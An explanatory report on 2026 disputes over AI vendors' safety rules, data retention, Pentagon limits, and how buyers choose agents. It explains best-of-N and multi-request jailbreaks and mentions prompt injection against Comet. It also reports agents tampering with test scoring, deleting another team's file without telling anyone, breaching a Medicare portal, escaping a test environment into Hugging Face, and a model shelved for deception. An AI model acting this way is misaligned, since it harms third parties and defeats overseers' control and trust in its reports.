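In 2026 Anthropic had public disputes with large companies and the Pentagon over its safety rules. The companies objected when Anthropic began storing their prompts to detect misuse, and within three months it agreed to let them hold the data themselves. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept those limits, and the government ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

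### Why Anthropic began storing prompts

On 9 June Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* ended zero data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To use either model on any platform, customers had to accept 30 days' storage of their prompts and the model's outputs. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes the rule as overriding earlier agreements, although companies that stayed on older models kept zero retention.

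The rule was a response to attacks in which each request looks harmless on its own. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A system that checks each conversation and then discards it can't compare the two conversations.

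Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one gets through. If a filter stops 99% of them, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Anyone who saw the 300 requests together would recognise the attack.

A vendor could catch this crude version by counting blocked requests, without keeping any text, but counting doesn't work when the attacker splits the job into requests that no filter would block. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Without a record of normal use, it is also hard to tell a company's employees from thieves using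 a stolen login.

Thirty days is a compromise, since an attacker who waits five weeks between steps outlasts it.

The rule did not change consumer plans, because they did not include zero retention and Anthropic already stored their users' prompts and outputs.

### What banks, hospitals and law firms objected to

Regulated companies often have to control who sees a document as well as where it is stored. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Under the June rule, a small group of approved Anthropic reviewers could read conversations that automated systems had flagged for potential serious harm. They worked in software that prevented copying, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Even with these controls, a law firm might have no right to let the reviewers read a client's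 file.

Flagged material could also be kept much longer than 30 days. In a Reuters report of 10 June, Babu gives a two-year limit for content that Anthropic's classifiers flag as breaking its usage policy. A bank's security team asks about attacks as part of its job, so its legitimate work may be more likely than most to trigger a flag.

A company that lets a new vendor store its clients' data may also have to notify every client and amend its contracts.

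Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, says that storing such data violates the EU's data protection law, which is too strong as a general statement. The law lets an outside company store personal data under a suitable contract, but the customer has to justify the storage and limit it to what is necessary.

A simpler objection is that nobody can steal data from a vendor that doesn't have it, or get it from that vendor through a court. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a court in *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including some that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect zero-retention customers because the company had never kept their data.

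### Who turned the model down

Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the new terms, according to Babu, citing The Verge. The concern, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, was that if Anthropic's systems flagged a conversation, an investigation could expose Microsoft's or its customers' information to a rival company. Meanwhile, Microsoft was selling the same model to customers through GitHub Copilot and its Foundry platform, as The Free Press Journal points out. This shows that a company may sell an agent its own lawyers have not cleared for staff, though doing so is not necessarily hypocritical, because each customer could weigh the risk to its own data.

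The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many other businesses also declined, but it doesn't give a number. Low use in June would be poor evidence of a boycott, because the government's export controls made the model unavailable to everyone for much of the month.

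A company that refused Fable 5 could not be sure that employees would keep its data out of the model. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its Pro and Max subscriptions at no extra charge until 22 June, according to Forrester. Employees could have used it through private accounts, where Anthropic stored their prompts under consumer terms. Any company data in those prompts would have been less protected than if the company had allowed the model.

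### OpenAI keeps zero retention, and Anthropic changes course

In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that its rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". It still called storage "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

OpenAI instead promised to keep zero data retention for eligible business customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August. It also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, in which automated software would look for patterns across a customer's requests, either in storage the customer controlled or on OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI would receive the category and severity of an alert, but no content. The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI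 keeps for manual review and legally required reports.

The next day, iTnews' *Anthropic plans to change enterprise data retention policy* reported that Anthropic would let businesses keep the data in their own cloud storage. Anthropic announced the arrangement on 1 September under the name Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

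Competition probably influenced the change, as the timing suggests, but OpenAI's announcement may have affected the interim offer more than the system's design. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important, and it could hardly have consulted them all in a day. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it earns most of its revenue from businesses, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes.

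### Who holds the data now

Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a public beta in late November. Kommersant's *Anthropic разрешила клиентам хранить данные в собственном облаке* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that customers still have to keep the data for 30 days and that Anthropic's software scans it every 15 minutes. The table compares the arrangements for a customer that wants zero retention.

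| | Before June | June rule | Interim option from September | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the prompts | Nobody at the vendor | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Nobody at the vendor | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| For how long | Not applicable | 30 days, or up to two years if flagged | Not applicable | 30 days |
| Which people can read them | Only the customer's | The customer's, and approved Anthropic reviewers after a flag | Only the customer's | Only the customer's |
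| Automated checks on each request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated checks across stored requests | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who investigates a pattern | Nobody | Anthropic | Nobody | The customer |

When the new system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that the customer's security staff can retrieve. The case doesn't include prompts or responses, so staff have to look those up in their own storage. According to Kommersant, Anthropic receives only a signal of a possible threat. On Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data stays in its environment. Pogorelec reports that support for Microsoft's Foundry was still to come.

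Under "zero data retention", the vendor now keeps nothing once it has transferred the data, but the customer must keep everything for a month. A law firm that wanted no record to exist anywhere would still have one, and an opponent in a lawsuit might ask the firm for the logs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that the customer also pays its cloud provider for storing, reading and moving the data.

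Customers also have to opt in to the protections. Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-held encryption keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a company that turns on only customer-owned storage should check who can still read its flagged conversations. A company that turns on none of them stays on the ordinary terms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days' storage as the default for Fable 5.2, released in November, and Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* still allows human review of flagged content through a controlled process.

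### What monitoring was lost

Anthropic gave up some monitoring during the transition. It still checked single requests, but it had no stored text to compare for customers with interim zero retention. Only weeks earlier, it had called such comparisons essential. It limited the risk by offering the option for customers' internal business applications, with separate terms for some products built on Claude. A bank's employees are less likely to be planning a cyberattack than anonymous members of the public, but that doesn't help if someone has stolen an employee's login. Anthropic can withdraw the option, including in response to misuse.

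Enterprise Frontier Safeguards makes it possible again to compare requests with one another, but the customer's staff now have to investigate what it finds. In a hypothetical example, a bank generates a million series of related requests a month, ten of which belong to attacks. The software catches nine of those and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest, or about 100, so only about one in twelve alerts is a real attack. The bank's staff may be better than Anthropic's at sorting the alerts because they know which colleagues are testing the bank's defences. But if they are too busy to look, or one of them is the attacker, Anthropic cannot read the conversation and intervene based on its contents.

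Anthropic may also find it harder to connect attacks on several companies. Each customer's text is stored separately, so Anthropic can compare the warnings it receives but not the prompts that triggered them.

Customers also have to take some privacy claims on trust. Monitoring software must decrypt data to scan it, so a promise that Anthropic's employees cannot see a prompt is weaker than a promise that its systems cannot see it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design when it announced its plans.

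### The Pentagon and the two limits

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over what a customer may do with a model. The company had sold Claude to the American military since 2025 under an agreement worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved.

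Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that in February President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that endanger national security.

The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law, not suppliers, decide what the armed forces may do. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The practical worry behind this position is that a vendor might object halfway through an operation when a commander is depending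 on its model.

It is fair to ask why the Pentagon would not rule out either use in the contract if it wanted neither, and why Anthropic needed a contract term against something illegal. Chief executive Dario Amodei answered the second question in a statement on 26 February, saying that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. His objection on weapons was that today's models are not reliable enough, so that limit could change if they improve. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who should decide whether to allow an act that is lawful but that the vendor considers unsafe.

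Hegseth first said that under the designation, no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. A week later, Amodei said the formal letter was narrower and covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon.

### Courts and contract terms

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. By late October, when it published its share-sale prospectus, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, Nolan reports.

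Some dealings between the two continued after the order. In June, Forrester listed the US government among those with access to Mythos 5, the more capable model that Anthropic offers only to approved users.

The government also tried to prevent disputes with other vendors over limits like Anthropic's. In March the General Services Administration proposed a standard clause giving agencies a licence to use AI for any lawful government purpose. Under the draft, an AI system could not refuse a request because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. The draft shows what the government wanted, but vendors may not have had to accept those terms.

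On the night of the designation, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The agreement allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. After critics said the wording was too loose, OpenAI added an explicit bar on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. If those terms work as OpenAI describes, the Pentagon agreed to much of what it had refused to accept from another vendor. Critics replied that a promise tied to current law would weaken if the law changed.

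### A weekend of uninstalls

Many consumers sided with Anthropic. The app-data company Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before, when OpenAI announced its agreement. Downloads of Claude rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, and Claude became the top free iPhone app in the United States.

The 295% increase means that almost four times as many people deleted the app as on the day before, but few people delete an app on an ordinary day. If we assume that one user in 1,000 normally does, about four in 1,000 would have done so that Saturday. Some of them may have kept their accounts and continued using ChatGPT in a browser. First place in an app store reflects recent downloads, not regular use, and Claude's downloads might have been rising anyway because Anthropic had run its first Super Bowl advertisement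 three weeks earlier.

Zou's June survey, about four months later, gives a rough check on how long the effect lasted, which daily figures from one weekend can't show. In the survey, 58% of respondents had ChatGPT as their main assistant and 25% had Gemini, leaving at most 17% for Claude and all other products. Some of that 17% may have switched because of the dispute and stayed, but Zou did not ask the same people in January, so the survey can't confirm this. ChatGPT still had a large lead after the protest.

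### One large buyer or 42,000 subscribers

A company that pays a vendor $10 million a year brings in about as much revenue as 42,000 people paying $20 a month. To exert the same financial pressure, those people would have to leave together, and the vendor would have to know why. Some of the people who deleted ChatGPT that weekend probably gave a reason in a one-star review, but most uninstalls come with no explanation.

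Large buyers can also ask for specific changes. Banks told Anthropic that they wanted their own storage, keys and reviewers, and security chiefs from the largest American banks worked with it on the design. Individual users could only stay or leave, and they did not benefit from the outcome. Anthropic's June rule still applies to subscribers outside enterprise plans, and Axios reports that OpenAI's zero-retention controls exclude its Free, Plus, Go and Pro users.

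Individuals can change apps in a morning, while a company may need months to approve a replacement and more time to adapt its instructions to the new model. A public protest can also hurt a vendor's reputation with employees and future customers, which may matter more to the vendor than the lost subscriptions.

The Pentagon could stop buying, like any customer, but unlike a bank it could also attach a legal label that frightened other customers. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute might cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The Pentagon's leverage came from state power as much as buying power, so the case is little guide to what an ordinary large customer could do.

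### Do buyers strengthen or weaken safety commitments?

The Pentagon applied more pressure than the banks did, yet Anthropic gave way only to the banks, most likely because the data dispute had a technical solution. Once engineers separated scanning the data from holding it, the banks could keep their records and Anthropic could keep most of its monitoring. Nobody found a similar solution to the dispute over whether a model may help select targets.

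Whether the banks weakened a safety commitment depends partly on whose safety one counts. Anthropic lost a check on misuse for some customers during the autumn, which could have harmed the victims of an undetected attack. The banks' clients gained protection against having their data leaked or read by someone unwelcome. A purchasing department gives more weight to its own clients than to strangers whom another user might attack with the same model. If this is typical, buyers will tend to strengthen the safeguards that protect them and negotiate to weaken those that mainly protect other people, unless the vendor can find a design that protects both groups.

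The Pentagon case fits that pattern only loosely. The people whom Anthropic's two limits protect, such as Americans under surveillance, had no part in the negotiation, and the buyer wanted the limits gone. But Anthropic refused to remove them, and some consumers rewarded it even though they had nothing to gain directly. Arguably, a limit also has little effect if the buyer can go to a competitor without it, so the exact terms of OpenAI's agreement matter.

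Two disputes are far too few to establish a tendency, especially as both involve the same unusually outspoken vendor. Public disputes are also a skewed sample, because when a customer privately persuades a vendor to add or waive a safeguard, it usually goes unreported. A fairer sample would include every change that several vendors made to their usage policies and storage terms over a few years, along with the customer requests that preceded each one, but only the vendors have those records.

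If Anthropic published how many customers turned on the new monitoring, how many alerts those customers investigated and how many proved real, outsiders could judge whether the system the banks helped design catches as much misuse as the one they rejected.

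## Which agents does each way of choosing favour, and are they safer?

Company reviews tend to favour established vendors, agents inside software the company already owns, and agents that can do little without a person's approval. Individuals tend to pick agents that are convenient, cheap and visibly capable. A company that limits an agent's access makes it safer to use, but there is little evidence that the agents companies choose are safer to begin with.

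### How approval favours familiar vendors

A purchasing process can favour familiar vendors even if nobody involved strongly prefers them, because small doubts add up across approvers. Suppose seven people must all approve an agent, and each approves a familiar vendor's agent 97% of the time and a newcomer's 90% of the time. If they decide independently, the familiar vendor's agent passes 81% of the time (0.97⁷) and the newcomer's 48% (0.90⁷). Real approvers talk to one another, which probably narrows the gap.

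Reviewers also have more work to do when the vendor is new. An existing vendor has already signed a contract and handed over its audit report, so reviewers need to check only what the agent adds. If something goes wrong later, an approver can more easily defend having chosen a well-known company.

Reviewers also favour narrow permissions and human approval, since they can verify a limit more easily than a failure rate. These limits make an ordinary agent safer, but they don't mean that reviewers picked a safer agent. If two companies buy the same product, the one that restricts it more should have fewer serious accidents.

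### Why large companies buy from vendors they know

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of senior managers at 100 large companies, conducted for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Of these companies, 65% preferred an established vendor's product when one was available, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. The last two are forms of convenience, so companies and individuals may differ less in their motives than in their purchasing procedures.

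The companies' purchases fit this preference. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports from the same survey that more than 90% had paid licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot and around 70% had GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft also owns.

The sample was not random, and Wang and colleagues warn that it may over-represent companies advanced in AI. The firm has a stake in OpenAI, but it also makes its money by funding start-ups, so it had little reason to exaggerate a preference for their older rivals.

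Buyers have sound safety reasons to prefer established vendors. These vendors have more customers, so their rare failures come to light sooner, and they have more money to pay claims. But an established vendor's agent may be just as new as a start-up's, and customers may trust it because they have used the vendor's email or database software for years. Some companies also seem to prefer what they have because they haven't tried anything else. In an earlier a16z survey, software developers' net promoter score for Microsoft Copilot, which measures how willing they are to recommend it, fell by 48 points after they tried Cursor.

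### What individuals' choices reward

In a free trial, an agent that completes a booking without interruption looks more capable than one that stops to ask. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one product of each kind. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout, while Perplexity's Comet continues on its own after the user makes a request. OpenAI had published a system card for its agent, but the Index found no safety evaluation or outside testing specific to Comet. Security researchers had also discovered several ways to make Comet follow instructions planted in web pages.

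Someone who compared ChatGPT with Perplexity's Comet for an afternoon might well prefer Comet, because its speed is easier to notice than its weaknesses. But far more people use ChatGPT than Perplexity's products, so individuals do not always end up with the riskier agent. Many of them probably chose ChatGPT because they knew the name, and its approval step came with that choice.

A low price can also lead people towards riskier agents. OpenClaw is free, and it is most useful to people who give it the broad access that a security reviewer would refuse.

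### The case that business customers reward safety

The argument that business customers make agents safer starts with their share of developers' revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's share-sale filing, that the company's revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. About $13.1 billion of that (80%) came from business customers who pay by usage. Many of their contracts let them reduce their use or leave with limited or no notice.

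On those figures, Anthropic earned about $2.2 billion a month from customers who could quickly reduce their spending. A company that pays by use can move half its tasks to another vendor the next morning, while one that has paid for a year in advance has to wait until renewal to punish a vendor. Business customers also have more to lose from an agent's harmful action than most individuals do, so a vendor that wants to keep them has a reason to prevent such actions.

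Anthropic is trying to make it harder for customers to leave by offering lower prices for non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. By June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, equal to roughly four months' revenue at the pace of the first half. Usage fees can also discourage caution, since a vendor earns more when an agent works for hours than when it pauses for a person's approval.

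The ability to leave matters for safety only if customers use it for that reason. Okta's *Survey* (2026) asked 150 IT and security managers in January whether an application's controls over agents would affect their decision to renew. In all, 98% said yes to some degree:

| Effect on renewal | Share of managers |
|---|---|
| Significant requirement | 17% |
| Strong positive influence | 59% |
| Moderate positive influence | 22% |

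Only the 17%, about 25 people, came close to saying they would refuse to renew without such controls. The others treated the controls as an advantage, which a lower price or a better product might outweigh. Okta sells this kind of software and used the survey to promote a technical standard it supports, so true interest may be lower.

### What a buyer's checks leave out

The concerns that managers named most often in Okta's survey were leaked data (83%) and agents with too much access (80%). These are mainly about systems and permissions. A company can address them well and still know little about whether the model tends to deceive people or exceed its instructions.

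Suppose 100 agents are on sale, of which 60 would pass a security review and 20 often exceed their instructions. If passing the review is unrelated to exceeding instructions, 12 of the 60 approved agents will often exceed theirs, which is 20%, the same share as before the review. The review improves the odds only if vendors that are careful about security are also careful about behaviour. If that link cut the number from 12 to six, the share among approved agents would fall to 10%.

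Such a link is plausible, but vendors may also focus on the proof that buyers ask for. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 25 had at least one documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2, but only five disclosed any internal safety results. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents, had several compliance certificates. An outside firm had also tried to break into it, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. HubSpot largely leaves customers to set guardrails for the agents they build.

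A buyer also has little reason to pay for other people's safety. Suppose a company can choose between two agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly price | €100,000 | €130,000 |
| Expected losses to the company | €10,000 | €5,000 |
| Expected losses to outsiders | €80,000 | €5,000 |
| Cost to the company | €110,000 | €135,000 |
| Cost to everyone | €190,000 | €140,000 |

A company that considers only its own costs will choose A, although B is €50,000 a year cheaper for society. It would switch to B if the law made it pay more than a third of the losses to outsiders. A consumer has the same incentive on a smaller scale.

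The two markets also share many of their models. Apart from agents made by Chinese developers with their own models, almost all the agents in the Index ran on OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A company's support agent and a consumer's shopping agent may therefore have the same tendency to mislead, even if their buyers chose them in different ways. Sharing models can benefit consumers, who get a better-behaved model for $20 a month if banks have demanded one. It can also harm businesses if a developer trains a model mainly to please the public. The difference between a "business agent" and a "consumer agent" may lie in the software and permissions around the model.

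### Business agents disclose the least

The Index suggests that vendors selling to businesses publish less about safety than other vendors, though they might be expected to publish more if business customers rewarded safety strongly. For each of 30 widely used agents, the researchers looked for public information on eight safety topics, such as guardrails, isolation from other systems and outside testing, and counted the topics on which they found none as of the end of 2025.

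| Type of agent | Number of agents | Topics with no public information | Average number of topics covered, out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business workflow | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) | 2.7 |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 3.2 |
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) | 4.5 |

Claude Code, which the researchers classed as a chat agent, was the only one with information on all eight. Excluding it raises the share of missing information for chat agents only to 48%, so that one product does not explain the gap.

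Part of the gap probably reflects who makes the agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have products in the chat group, and they publish long reports on their models. Many business platforms run on models that other companies built, and the researchers did not credit the platforms for the model developers' tests. The categories also don't exactly match the two ways of choosing, since many businesses buy Claude Code.

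A large buyer may also know more than the public, because it can ask for test results under a confidentiality agreement. A vendor that answers such requests has less need to publish the results. A small firm that cannot insist on a meeting, or an employee who signs up alone, has only the public record. The researchers gave all 30 developers four weeks to correct their entries, and only four sent substantive comments.

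Disclosure is also not the same as safety, since a vendor can describe a weak guardrail in detail or keep quiet about a strong one. But the figures do show that selling to businesses has not been enough to make vendors open about safety.

The Index also casts doubt on whether business agents have narrow permissions. They tend to have a more limited range of actions than other agents, but six platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google's Gemini Enterprise, let an agent start work when an email arrives or a record changes and finish without human involvement. Breeze requires approval by default, but users can set up agents that run in the background without it. The Index found no documented way to stop four agents, three of which were business platforms. Company reviewers who require approval and a stop button therefore can't assume that a product includes either.

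Agents from well-known vendors can have security problems too. Eight of the 30 agents had known security incidents or reported concerns, including products from Microsoft, Google and ServiceNow. Popular products get more attention from security researchers, so this doesn't mean that large vendors' agents are less secure.

### Cheating rates and market shares

A more direct comparison would measure how agents behave. The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* at the start of December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each version five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an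 agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates among the 20 models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports that some downloadable models, from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, were among the worst, though two closed models did worse. The table shows some of the results alongside the companies' market positions. The business figures are the shares of spending that respondents to the a16z company survey forecast for 2026, and the consumer figures come from Zou's June survey.

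| Developer | Large companies' spending on models | Consumers' main assistant | Cheating rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 53% | 58% | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% |
| Anthropic | 18% | At most 17% | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, both 4.1% |
| Google | 18% | 25% | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |

OpenAI has the lowest cheating rate and leads among both business customers and consumers, so the table cannot separate the two groups' influence. Its lead among businesses fits the idea that they reward good behaviour, but Anthropic and Google have the same forecast share of business spending and very different cheating rates.

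A large market share may lead to better behaviour as well as result from it, because a developer with more revenue can spend more on training and testing. The managers also made their forecasts in January, long before Gray Swan tested these models, so the test results can't have influenced them. A buyer could also reject a cheating agent just because it fails to do the job. A low cheating rate would then show that customers reward good work, which only partly overlaps with safety.

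Small differences in the rates mean little because each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, which is more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% is too high to come from a few scenarios, since it is equivalent to cheating every time in almost 16.

Google's models differ from one another much more than OpenAI differs from Anthropic. So a company that approves "Google" because it has used Google's email for ten years has learned little about the agent, and still needs to know which model the agent uses.

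Cheating on small tasks may predict worse conduct. Cawley (2026) reports that view in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and Anthropic research from August, as InternetUA describes it, found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. But a low cheating rate on one test doesn't show that a model is safe. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. In September, AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra, then on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Two months later, OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate with a newer version. That is too short a time for a change in its customers to explain the result.

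### Did buyers leave after the incidents of 2026?

On 19 June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from official emails and text messages. The agent, an internal one assigned to research medical spending, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacked into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

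OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August. They did not tell Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, until 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach. Their email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for a day and a half.

A purchasing review at Services Australia could not have prevented this, because the agency had not deployed the agent. The same is true of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Both victims were outsiders whose losses would not appear in any customer's comparison of vendors.

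The Australian response came mostly from politicians. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was extremely concerned and that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and announced its own Australian taskforce. A small business in the same position would have had much less influence.

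There is little evidence that customers have left a vendor over safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, though growth had slowed. The explanations offered for the slowdown are disappointing models, a strong rival in OpenAI's Astra, and the storage rule for Fable, which Anthropic had introduced to catch misuse. If the storage rule did contribute, some customers bought less from Anthropic because of a safety measure.

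Total revenue is a crude measure for this question. If customers who brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue had left, the others would have had to spend 61% more to produce the same growth, which is possible in such a fast-growing market. The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches may also have led some customers to choose Anthropic, because they involved OpenAI's agents.

Palazzolo reports in *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* that large customers were renegotiating their yearly contracts with model developers and that some resisted bigger commitments. Price, falling use or doubts about safety could explain this resistance.

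Other reports also suggest that companies kept their vendors and restricted their agents. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports that fear of rogue agents was leading firms to limit how much agents do on their own. In August, TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) recommended similar limits and described ways to contain failures and recover from them. In November, Murphy's *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (2026) listed agents' permissions and model changes among the challenges that seven technology leaders named for 2027. These reports mostly cover opinions and intentions, not the terms of contracts.

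This response makes sense for a buyer. A company can lower an agent's spending limit in an afternoon, while a new vendor may take months to approve and could have similar faults. Many large companies could also move sensitive work to another model without ending a contract, since 81% of those in the a16z survey used or were testing three or more model families. Outsiders would see almost no sign of this, but the vendor would notice it in its usage figures.

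### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) explains that the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of staying within its authority and of reporting what it had done. OpenAI had intended to use it in both ChatGPT and Codex, so one internal decision kept it from both consumers and businesses.

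Customers had not asked for Astra 6.1 to be scrapped. They could not have tested an unreleased model, and most purchasing reviews would have missed its faults anyway. But they did know they would have to wait. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models because of the delay. The announcement also came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, where a new model would have been useful publicity.

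This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's own standards, not customer demand, stopped the release. Customers may still have influenced those standards. OpenAI's managers could expect to lose business if they released a deceptive coding agent and companies found out, and they had just been through the Medicare affair. They also had regulators to consider. Jain also said that development had to be safe inside the company as well as for users, a reason that has little to do with sales. The Medicare breach, which involved an internal agent, shows why internal safety matters.

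OpenAI said it would use the same underlying model for later versions. In mid-November, about seven weeks after the announcement, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. Outsiders can't tell how much the extra work contributed to that low rate, because they never had access to the shelved version. But OpenAI does not seem to have had to choose between a safe model and a competitive one for long.

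Standards can also come from a company's legal structure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of its directors. In principle, this structure lets the board turn down revenue for the sake of people who will never be customers. Mowshowitz, however, argues that the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to avoid them.

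Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but no private company should make it, because the next company may decide differently. Customers would offer little protection if it did. If a rival had released a model with the same faults, a consumer would mainly have noticed that it was new and capable, and a company might have approved it after checking the vendor's audit report, storage terms and permissions.
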